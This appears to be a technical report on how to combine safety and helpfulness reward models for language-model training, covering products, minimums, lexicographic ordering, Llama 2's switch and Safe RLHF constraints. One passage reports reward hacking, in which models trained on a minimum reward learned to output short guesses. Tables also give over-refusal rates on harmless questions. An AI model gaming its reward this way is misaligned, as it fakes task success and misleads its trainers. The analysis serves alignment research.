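The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's written policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. A response can get a high helpfulness score h either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. A severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is. When a full answer would violate the written policy, the model being trained can still get a reward by helping in another way.

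Two comparisons tested the method. The first was a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training. The second compared OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, and these models differed in many respects besides safety training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
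|---|---:|---:|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. In the controlled comparison, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about level on malicious ones, except for a slight drop on those about illicit activity. The remaining failures were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

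These experiments can't show that a product works better than a sum, because they compare two approaches to safety training rather than two ways of combining the same scores. The two approaches also used different supervised examples before reinforcement learning. The method does supply the zero that a product needs, because the graders score each response against a written policy and not only against other responses.

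The safety score for severe violations must be exactly 0. If the grader gave them 0.1, a fully helpful set of dangerous instructions would earn 0.1 and beat a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05. A refusal with a helpfulness score of 0 earns 0, the same as the worst violation, which is why the reward for indirect help matters.

When both scores are above zero, their product is compensatory, meaning a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. A borderline response with a safety score of s = 0.5 and h = 1 earns 0.5, so it outranks a fully compliant response with h = 0.4, which earns 0.4. Likewise, the less safe policy had the higher product in the language-learning example at the start of the report. Squaring the safety scores would reverse the ranking of the two responses, because the borderline one would earn 0.25 and the compliant one would still earn 0.4. The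 spacing of the safety grades between 0 and 1 therefore acts as a hidden weight, although multiplying all of them by the same positive constant would not change the ranking.

### Taking the lowest score

A stricter rule rates each response by its lowest score, so that no strength can make up for a weakness. This works only if the scores have comparable levels, as the five-point shift in the cleaning-products example showed, and comparable scales. In the running example, B wins by 1.0 to 0.5, but if the safety scores triple, A wins by 1.5 to 1.0.

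Comparable scores don't guarantee that training will work. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so taking their minimum gave the same result as multiplying them. The table shows the share of problems solved within four attempts and the share of responses that were both correct and short.

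| Training reward | 1.7B, solved | 1.7B, correct and short | 4B, solved | 4B, correct and short |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 4.3% | 63.4% | 11.8% |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2% | 12.5% | 21.9% | 20.5% |
| Gated product | 45.3% | 16.4% | 58.1% | 33.2% |

With the minimum, both models learned to guess in about nine tokens. A guess is occasionally right, whereas a long correct solution earns nothing, so training did nothing to preserve the ability to solve problems. The policies trained on the gated product produced more responses that were both correct and short, which is what the minimum rewards. The minimum therefore described the goal correctly but was too weak a training signal to reach it.

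The gated product treats one reward as primary. For a primary reward P and a secondary reward S, with a weight λ, it is

$$r = P \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda S}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1, as in these experiments, a correct long answer earns 0.5, a correct short one earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. If safety were the primary reward, a safe but unhelpful response would earn 0.5 and an unsafe one would earn 0. Li and colleagues choose the primary reward by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the policy least. They picked correctness this way in all their tests. The same method might not select safety, because a policy can earn a safety reward by learning to refuse everything, which would be a large change. A developer who already knows that safety comes first does not need this method.

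Taking the minimum score is easier to justify when all the reward models estimate the same thing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several models for one objective and compares using their average score, their minimum score, and their average minus a penalty for disagreement. The average offers little protection if one model wrongly gives a response a very high score, because the policy can still exploit that error. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the response.

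Even here, the free constant for each prompt causes trouble. Suppose one safety model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, and a second scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.8. The minimum favours B by 0.8 to 0.5. If the first model's scores for this prompt had been five points higher, the minimum would always come from the second model, and A would win by 1.0 to 0.8. *Helping or Herding? (2023)* makes this point and adds a term to the training loss to remove the freedom:

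$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2\big]$$

This pushes the average of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Unlike the batch version, it applies to each pair separately, so it also fixes the constant for each prompt. It doesn't fix the scale, because 1 and −1 average zero just as 10 and −10 do. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centres the scores after training instead. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts from each model's score that model's average score on other responses to the same prompt, using data that model wasn't trained on.

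Centring works for an ensemble because zero should mean the same thing for every member. Centring a helpfulness model and a safety model would set each model's zero at the midpoint of a typical pair on its own criterion. If most responses to a dangerous request are unsafe, a response slightly above the safety midpoint may still be unsafe.

*OneTrans-GSR* tested the third kind of ensemble with real customers, averaging three reward models' scores and subtracting 0.01 times their standard deviation. With a single reward model, the estimated improvement in sales value was 33.7%, but actual sales per user rose by 1.41%. With the ensemble, the estimate was 28.7% and the actual rise was 2.63%. The estimates and the actual results use different measures, and the test didn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the averaging. An ensemble also can't correct an error that all its members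 share.

### Weighting safety rules by entropy

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but chooses the weights from the distribution of each criterion's scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, used a language model to rate responses from about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They then measured the entropy H of each rule's ratings, which is highest when all ratings are equally common and zero when every response gets the same one. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on the two source datasets. ENCORE therefore gives them less weight:

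$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

Here τ, set to 2, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. On RewardBench's safety tasks, the resulting model scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network trained to choose the weights. With a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights scored 77.7%.

Li and colleagues suggest that a high-entropy rule resembles random guessing, and they prove that learning the weights by Bradley-Terry training gives almost no weight to a rule that doesn't separate better from worse responses. But a rule could spread its ratings evenly over ten levels, maximizing its entropy, and still always rate the better response higher. The correlation is therefore an empirical finding about these ten rules and this kind of rater, and a developer would need to check it again for other reward models.

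ENCORE's weights come from training data, so adding another response at deployment can't change them. But they don't correct for scale. Entropy depends on how often each rating occurs, not on its size, so tripling one rule's ratings would triple that rule's effect on the combined score without changing its weight. ENCORE avoids this by using ratings from 0 to 1 for every rule, but separately trained Bradley-Terry models don't share a fixed range. Their scores are also continuous, so a developer would have to sort them into bins before calculating entropy, and the choice of bins would affect the result.

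Entropy also doesn't measure how serious a violation is. A rule whose ratings almost never show a violation has low entropy and gets a high weight, which may suit rare but catastrophic harms. But a rule about subtle medical dangers might have widely spread ratings and get a low weight, even though breaking it could kill someone.

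## Ranking safety first

A developer who refuses to trade safety for helpfulness doesn't need to weight the two scores. They can use a lexicographic rule, which ranks responses by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties. This rule doesn't require the scores to share a scale, and how it ranks two responses doesn't depend on which others are present. But reward model scores almost never tie, so in practice the rule ignores helpfulness. The usual fixes for this bring back either rank reversal or dependence on scale.

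### The rule and its price

The rule works like a dictionary, which compares the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. If s is a response's safety score and h its helpfulness score, then

$$y \succ y' \iff s(y) > s(y') \;\text{ or }\; \big(s(y) = s(y') \text{ and } h(y) > h(y')\big)$$

The ranking depends only on the order of the scores within each criterion. A developer could triple every safety score, add a different constant for each prompt or apply any other increasing function without changing the ranking. Adding a third response can't reverse the order of the other two, because the rule compares them using only their own scores.

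On the question about cleaning products, the rule puts the gas instructions last, as it should. But it puts the refusal first, because the refusal scores 3.0 on safety and the careful answer scores 2.0. The rule ignores the careful answer's four-point lead on helpfulness. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, make the same objection with the example of a house buyer who cares most about price. Few such buyers would turn down a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) notes that because of this rigidity, many researchers treat the rule as a rough heuristic rather than an exact guide to decisions.

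The problem is worse with continuous scores, because even a meaningless difference in safety decides the ranking. The two pancake recipes in the earlier example scored 2.99 and 3.01 on safety, a gap that predicts only 50.5% of annotators would judge the second recipe safer. The lexicographic rule still picks the second, although it scores 1.0 on helpfulness and the first scores 3.0. If 16 responses are equally safe and the safety model's errors are unrelated to helpfulness, the rule has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the most helpful response.

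Small safety gaps are unreliable. When Meta tested its safety reward model for Llama 2 in 2023, the model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the safety pairs in which they had called one response significantly better. It agreed on 55.3% of the pairs they had marked as negligibly better or unsure, which is little better than guessing.

Since exact ties are rare, the rule amounts to using the safety model alone. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested the effect of this in training by using a safety judge's probability as the only reward. Attacks on a Llama model with harmful requests then succeeded only 4.0% and 15.3% of the time, but all 15 saved versions of the model lost to the original on a general helpfulness test. Adding a helpfulness reward on harmless and general prompts raised the win rate against the original to 59.4% and 53.2%. In three of four runs, attacks succeeded no more often than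 with the safety reward alone. The added reward didn't fully restore helpfulness in a Qwen model, which still lost to its original version.

### Ignoring small differences

Treating two responses as equally safe when their scores are close, an obvious repair, can produce cycles. Tversky (1969) showed this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* with the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence tests are unreliable. The employer treats candidates within three IQ points of each other as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one.

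The same thing can happen with reward models. Suppose the tolerance on safety is 0.5. Response X scores 0 on safety and 3 on helpfulness, Y scores 0.4 and 2, and Z scores 0.8 and 1.

| Pair | Safety gap | Deciding criterion | Winner |
|---|---:|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.4 | Helpfulness | X |
| Y and Z | 0.4 | Helpfulness | Y |
| X and Z | 0.8 | Safety | Z |

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so none of the three is best. If a program goes through the responses one at a time and keeps the winner of each comparison, the last response always wins.

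Tversky produced such cycles in people. He offered students pairs of gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Many chose the larger prize when two gambles were similar and the better chance when they were very different. He picked eight students who had shown this pattern in a preliminary session, and six of them then made cyclical choices. One student described the pattern accurately but, when asked, said they did not think it could lead to cycles, though they were not sure.

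Manzini and Mariotti avoid the cycle by eliminating responses in stages. Their procedure measures every response against the safest one in the candidate set S and keeps those within the tolerance δ:

$$M(S) = \Big\{\, y \in S : s(y) \ge \max_{y' \in S} s(y') - \delta \,\Big\}$$

The most helpful survivor then wins. This always produces a winner, but the winner depends on the candidate set. If X and Y are the only candidates, both survive and X wins. Adding Z raises the highest safety score to 0.8, so X drops out and Y wins. The repair therefore removes the cycle but introduces a rank reversal, because adding a losing candidate changes which of the other two wins.

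*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of tolerance in training and compares each policy with the best remaining one. A very small tolerance makes reversals rarer, but it also lets meaningless differences decide the ranking again.

The effect of the tolerance also depends on the safety model's scale. If training had tripled the safety scores, every gap in the table would exceed 0.5 and Z would beat both others. If the scores were half as large, every gap would fall within the tolerance and X would beat both others. For a well-calibrated Bradley-Terry model, a tolerance of 0.5 means ignoring safety differences on which fewer than about 62% of annotators would agree. But agreement doesn't measure severity, so the rule could still ignore a serious hazard.

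### A fixed pass mark

The other repair sets a pass mark τ in advance and ignores any safety above it. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the two approaches with a journey. A tolerance is like asking to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, and a pass mark is like asking to arrive within 30 minutes. Their rule lowers any score above the mark to the mark itself and then applies the ordinary lexicographic rule to the pair

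$$\big(\min(s(y),\, \tau),\; h(y)\big)$$

All responses that reach the mark now tie on safety, so they are ranked by helpfulness. The ranking can't contain cycles, because it is lexicographic and uses two fixed numbers for each response. Adding a third response can't reverse the order of two others, because the mark doesn't depend on which responses are being compared.

With a pass mark of 0, the careful answer about cleaning products comes first, followed by the vague warning, the refusal and the gas instructions. The rule still ranks failing responses by safety. If it ranked them by helpfulness instead, it would choose the most helpful unsafe response whenever every sample failed, and that response could well be the most dangerous. *Jev-as-a-Reward* reports that safety training was less effective when the judge's probability was turned into a simple pass or fail, which is also some reason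 to keep finer distinctions below the mark.

Deciding where to put the mark is difficult. The careful answer wins if the mark is above −1.0 and no higher than 2.0. At or below −1.0, the gas instructions also pass and win on helpfulness. Above 2.0, the careful answer fails and the refusal wins. For X, Y and Z, a mark of 0 puts X first, 0.4 puts Y first, and 0.5 puts Z first.

These numbers are in the safety model's own units, so the scale and shift of its scores matter again. If training had produced safety scores five points higher, the gas instructions would score 4.0 and pass a mark of 0. If it had produced scores half as large, a mark of 1.5 would change the winner from the careful answer to the refusal. One solution is to set the mark for each prompt at the score of a reference response that people have judged barely acceptable.

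Even when the safety threshold is well placed, a response that misses it by 0.01 ranks below every response that passes, even useless ones. The safety model's errors therefore matter most for responses near the threshold.

Pass marks also make it harder to train agents that take many steps. Tercan and Prabhu found that adaptations of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action, often perform badly with them. The right next action can depend on how much of the required safety or progress the agent has already secured, which these adaptations don't track. Tercan and Prabhu's own method adjusts the policy directly, improving the most important objective still below its mark while trying to preserve those ranked above it.

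### Why a single reward can't express the rule

The lexicographic rule can rank a fixed set of responses, but reinforcement learning compares policies, which produce responses with certain probabilities. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when a person's preferences over such gambles amount to maximising the average of a single number. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and must satisfy independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if gamble p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

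Safety-first preferences violate continuity. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that without this condition, preferences can still be represented by averages, but each outcome may need a list of numbers, which one compares lexicographically. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a simple case in which exactly two numbers are enough. Their "Safety First" axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. If preferences over the safe outcomes are continuous, the two numbers are

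$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\; u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe} \\ (-1,\; 0) & \text{if } o \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

where u′ is the ordinary utility of a safe outcome. A policy that follows these preferences minimises the probability of the unsafe outcome and considers utility only among policies that tie on that probability. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to sequences of events. They prove that under mild conditions there is a fixed policy, with no random choices, that is best from every starting point. This doesn't always hold for methods that instead limit the average harm.

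The axiom is so strict that it ranks a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of harm above a far more useful one with a chance of 1.001 in a million. Few developers could measure that difference, and many wouldn't want to choose a policy because of it. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the approach suits only objectives that people cannot trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice.

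Ranking safety first is less robust to changes of scale when policies are compared by their average scores. Suppose one policy always scores 2 on safety, and another scores 0 and 4.2 equally often. The second policy has the higher average, 2.1. If we take the square root of every score, the order of individual responses stays the same, but the averages become 1.41 and 1.02, so the first policy ranks higher. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the ranking.

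No single reward can reproduce the strict lexicographic rule. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses: G is safe and helpful, D is safe and dull, and U is unsafe. A single reward has to rank them in that order, say with values of 11, 10 and 0. One policy always answers D, while another answers G with probability 1 − ε and U with probability ε. The lexicographic rule ranks the first policy higher whenever ε is above zero. The average reward is higher for the second policy whenever $11(1-\varepsilon) > 10$, which is true for any ε below about 9.1%. Rewards of 1,001, 1,000 and 0 lower that limit to about 0.1%, but no finite rewards can bring it to zero.

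Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that if a single reward based only on the current state and action orders all policies in the same way as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. A single reward of this kind therefore cannot reproduce the lexicographic rule, except in degenerate cases, such as when the rewards already agree about every policy. It also cannot reproduce a rule that maximises one reward once another reaches a threshold, unless every policy reaches the threshold, none does, or the rewards agree.

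The theorem is about the order of all policies, not only which one is best. A developer could give a reward of 1 to the response that the lexicographic rule ranks first and 0 to every other response, and the best policy would always produce the top-ranked response. But this scheme gives the same reward to a slightly dull answer and to instructions for making toxic gas. Skalse and Abate argue that the whole order matters because training in complex settings rarely reaches the best possible policy.

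### Imitating the rule with a large weight

A developer might hope that a weighted sum with a very large weight on safety comes close enough. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, use this idea to justify Self-Priority Alignment, a method in which a language model creates its own training data. They define the utility of a response as

$$u(y) = \lambda\, s(y) + h(y)$$

and prove that it ranks responses lexicographically if λ is large enough. If helpfulness scores lie between −M and M, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero gap between two safety scores, it is enough that

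$$\lambda > \frac{2M}{d_{\min}}$$

Even the smallest safety advantage then outweighs the largest possible difference in helpfulness. In SPA, the language model gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so M is 10, the smallest gap is 1, and any weight above 20 works. Any weight above 9 would also work, because two helpfulness scores can differ by at most 9.

Bradley-Terry scores have no upper or lower limit, and the gap between two safety scores can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed weight on safety guarantees that it ranks first. With a weight of 1,000, a two-point lead on helpfulness outweighs any safety gap below 0.002. A finite dataset has a smallest nonzero safety gap, so a large enough weight exists for it, but the policy may later generate responses whose safety scores are closer together.

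Raising the weight also magnifies errors. With a weight of 1,000, the worse pancake recipe leads by 18 points because of its meaningless 0.02 advantage on safety. With β at 1, policy training would multiply the worse recipe's odds relative to the better one by about 66 million. A large weight can therefore fail to match the lexicographic rule on the smallest safety gaps and still reproduce the rule's worst fault, which is letting meaningless gaps decide the ranking, when the gaps are slightly larger.

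SPA's actual training doesn't use λ. The model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and writes an improved response. Huang and colleagues discard prompts where the improved response doesn't beat all the others on both criteria, and prompts whose scores vary too much or not at all. They then form pairs in lexicographic order and train the model to prefer the higher-ranked response, but they weight each pair by the difference between the two responses' plain totals. If the preferred response scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and the other scores 7 and 6, both totals are 13 and the pair has a weight of zero. Priority for safety matters most when the two criteria conflict, but the model learns nothing from a conflict in which the gain in safety equals the loss in helpfulness.

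Huang and colleagues compared SPA with several alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-4o as the judge. In the weighted alternatives, the model learned from pairs ranked by a weighted sum of the same kind of scores that SPA uses. Another alternative, Self-Criticism, is an earlier method in which a model evaluates and improves its own responses.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---:|---:|
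| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Self-Criticism | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| Weighted sum, 6:4 for harmlessness | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weighted sum, 7:3 | 9.80 | 5.94 |
| Weighted sum, 8:2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Weighted sum, 9:1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |

SPA matched the best weighted sum on harmlessness and beat it on helpfulness. But harmlessness didn't rise steadily with its weight, and the 8:2 version scored lowest of all, so differences of a few tenths between these training runs may be noise. SPA has a higher combined score than Self-Criticism only if harmlessness counts more than about 2.2 times as much as helpfulness. Huang and colleagues reported combined scores with weights of 5, 10 and 20.

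Their results on WildGuard, a harder set of safety prompts, show that a strict safety-first rule can choose a different model depending on the judge. GPT-4o gave SPA 8.85 for harmlessness and 6.22 for helpfulness, and gave 9.79 and 3.20 to a model trained to imitate the preferred responses. The rule would choose the imitation model, despite its very low helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave SPA 8.22 and 6.40 and the imitation model 7.46 and 6.42, so the same rule would choose SPA.

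### Llama 2's switch between scores

Meta's developers gave safety priority in a different way when they trained Llama 2. They tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe responses, and their reward switched between the two reward models:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ and $R_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores after the logistic function converts them to numbers between 0 and 1. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If their prompts had no safety tag, the other 45% would have received the helpfulness score.

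The threshold corresponds to a raw safety score of −1.73, so like any pass mark, it depends on the scale and shift of the model's scores. If every raw score rose by one point, a response that had scored −2 would pass.

After the switch, the developers reversed the logistic function and whitened the results, rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They did this to make training more stable and balance the reward against the KL penalty. Whitening rescales the switch's output as a whole, so it doesn't make a point of safety comparable with a point of helpfulness.

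The switch can score two responses to the same prompt with different models. Suppose the prompt has no safety tag. One response has a safety score of 0.14, so it fails the safety check and receives that score as its reward. Another has a safety score of 0.90 but a helpfulness score of only 0.10, so it passes and receives 0.10. The failed response gets the higher reward. Reversing the logistic function turns the two rewards into −1.82 and −2.20, and whitening preserves their order. As with conditioned rewards, consistently putting safety first would require giving failed responses a lower reward than any safe response could get.

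On tagged prompts, helpfulness does not affect the reward. If the question about cleaning products were tagged, the refusal would earn more than the careful answer. Meta's developers may have softened this effect by mixing 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training data. They found that this improved accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

Developers still use switches of this kind. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, rewards a response to a harmful prompt with 1 minus the probability that it gives real help with the request. For a harmless prompt, the reward is 65% the probability that the response is useful and 35% the probability that it isn't a refusal. Each prompt's label in the training data determines which formula applies, so all responses to a prompt are scored the same way and no safety threshold is needed. The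 method also limits average harm and average refusals, but it still depends on correct labels, and a partly harmful prompt has to go in one group or the other.

### Safe-first preference data

A developer can also put safety first when labelling the reward models' training data. Meta's developers did this in part, by leaving out any safety pair in which annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In the data they kept, both responses were safe in 47% of pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%.

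*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested a more complete version, in which the more helpful response is preferred if both responses in a pair are safe, and the less harmful one otherwise. This is the pass-mark rule with a safety label in place of a number, so no reward model's scale or shift can affect it. The researchers then trained a policy on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

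They used this method as a simple baseline. Their own method trains models on each preference and on its opposite, then combines the differences between the models' parameters. They also tested Reward Soup, which averages the parameters of policies trained with separate reward models, and Safe-RLHF, which limits average harm during training. The table gives GPT-4o's scores for Llama-3.1-8B and the share of harmless questions each model refused to answer.

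| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe-first pairs | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |

The model trained on safe-first pairs refused the fewest harmless questions but was also the least harmless, by a wide margin. The methods differ in much more than how they order the two criteria. Reward Soup and Safe-RLHF used reinforcement learning and took 31 and 19 hours to train, compared with one hour for the safe-first model. Still, the result is a warning that putting safety first in the labels doesn't guarantee a safe policy. DPO trains the model only to make one response in a pair more likely relative to the other, so when both are unsafe, training still favours the less harmful one.

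## Safety as a constraint on training

Safe-first labels rank the responses within each pair, but they don't limit how much harm the trained policy may do overall. In constrained training, the developer sets a limit on average harm, and the training algorithm looks for the most helpful policy within that limit. The algorithm also finds the weight for safety, so the developer doesn't have to choose one.

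### Turning a limit into a weight

Constrained methods usually replace the safety score with a cost c, which is higher for more harmful responses. For a limit d, the problem is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

Both averages run over all the training prompts and the policy's responses to them. The standard solution is the Lagrangian method, which moves the limit into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, called the multiplier:

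$$L(\theta,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big)$$

Training then repeats three steps:

1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The algorithm updates the policy to raise the average of r − λc, less the KL penalty.
3. The algorithm compares the average cost with the limit and changes λ to max(0, λ + α(E[c] − d)), where α is a step size.

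While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and the next update gives more weight to reducing harm. λ falls once the average drops below the limit, which shifts weight back toward helpfulness.

In the running example, A is 2 points more helpful than B and 1 point less safe. If the zero of the cost scale is halfway between them, A has a cost of 0.5 and B has a cost of −0.5. If they are the only possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β is 1, then a policy with no cost limit answers A 88% of the time, at an average cost of 0.38. With the average cost limited to zero, the policy can answer A at most half the time. The multiplier rises to 2, which makes the two responses' totals equal, so the policy gives each of them half the time.

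A limit on average cost doesn't make any new trade-offs available, because the policy still trains on a weighted sum of reward and cost at every step. Average reward and average cost are linear in the policy's probabilities, and the KL penalty is convex. So as long as some policy stays strictly below the limit, the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for a weighted sum whose weight is the final multiplier. The difference is that the developer sets a limit on cost instead of an exchange rate between reward and cost.

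### Safe RLHF and its cost model

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They first formulated the problem with a limit on every response, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average across responses instead.

Their helpfulness model used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the cost model, annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the responses by harmlessness. Let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, and let $y_w$ be the more harmful response in a pair. The loss is

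$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first term depends only on the difference between two costs. The second treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. The cost that best fits this second term is again the log-odds that annotators call the response unsafe, which is zero when they split evenly. Adding five to every cost would not change the first term but would make the second fit worse, so the labels supply the zero point that a plain Bradley-Terry model lacks.

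Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Elo scores based on human ratings rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The constraint can't explain all of this improvement, because from the second round the researchers also trained on prompts that had defeated the previous model.

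The Safe RLHF paper also compared its method with weighted sums of reward and cost, using seven fixed weights on the cost from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4's judgements still favoured Safe RLHF. Some fixed weight has the same best policy as the limit on cost, so the experiment can't show whether Safe RLHF outperformed them because the right weight fell between the ones tested or because changing the weight during training helped.

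Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dispute the zero point. They argue that k responses to a prompt give only k labels but k(k−1)/2 pairs, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and raise a safe response's cost above zero merely because the other responses were safer. That count doesn't match the loss above, which includes a response's label in every pair the response belongs to. Suppose the safe response with the highest cost has a cost above zero. In each pair with another safe response, its label contributes a gradient of more than 0.5 toward a lower cost, while the comparison contributes at most 0.5 toward a higher one, so training lowers its cost.

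A cost model that scores many prompts can still misplace the zero that separates safe from unsafe responses when the text is unfamiliar. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. Human judges counted 89% of Safe RLHF's responses as appropriate, but its own cost model counted only 7%. The researchers attribute the gap to the cost model's sensitivity to words such as "dangerous".

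Their own cost model is a classifier that learns only from safe and unsafe labels and outputs a probability. It classified 91% of the same responses as appropriate. Dai and colleagues had earlier tried using a classifier's scores as the cost and found that harmlessness improved much less, so the evidence on dropping the comparisons conflicts. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* trains its model on both safety labels and comparisons, which pair the same response under a stricter and a more lenient written policy. The model's score lies between 0 and 1. Other researchers still use Safe RLHF's released cost model, for example in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

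### Which changes to the scores matter

With a limit of zero, the scale of the cost model has no effect on the solution. Multiply every cost by a positive number k. The average of kc is at most zero exactly when the average of c is, so the same policies meet the limit. The objective doesn't contain the cost, so it still ranks those policies in the same order, and the best one is unchanged. The Lagrangian shows how the multiplier adjusts:

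$$L_k(\theta,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \lambda k\,\mathbb{E}[c] = L(\theta, k\lambda)$$

If the multiplier settled at λ* before the cost was scaled by k, it now settles at λ*/k. The effective weight of the cost is the multiplier times the scale, so it is still λ*. A fixed weight would not adjust this way.

Other changes do alter the solution. The table applies several of them to responses A and B.

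| Change | Cost of A | Cost of B | Limit | Final multiplier | Share of A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 50% |
| Costs tripled | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 1 subtracted from each cost | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 88% |
| Only positive costs doubled | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.80 | 33% |
| Stricter limit | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 3.10 | 25% |
| Stricter limit, costs tripled | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.78 | 42% |

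Adding a constant b(x) to the cost of every response to each prompt x has the same effect as shifting the cost limit by the average of b(x) over prompts. Plain Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine these constants, so a developer who uses such a model as the cost doesn't know what limit they are enforcing. Doubling only the positive costs preserves the order of the responses and the sign of each cost, but it changes the policy because the constraint applies to the average cost, which depends on the sizes of the costs.

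If the limit d is not zero, the constraint depends on the cost model's scale. Requiring the average of kc to be at most d is the same as requiring the average of c to be at most d/k. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in their first round and −3 in the other two. They used a new cost model each round, so −3 may not have meant the same level of safety in both later rounds.

The proof covers the solution, not the path training takes to reach it. With the simple update in step 3, tripling the costs makes the multiplier move three times as fast and each unit of it count three times as much, so the effective weight moves nine times as fast. Safe RLHF uses a different update, $\ln\lambda' = \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda(\mathbb{E}[c]-d)$. If the limit is zero and the developer also divides the starting multiplier by k, the effective weight follows the same path at any scale.

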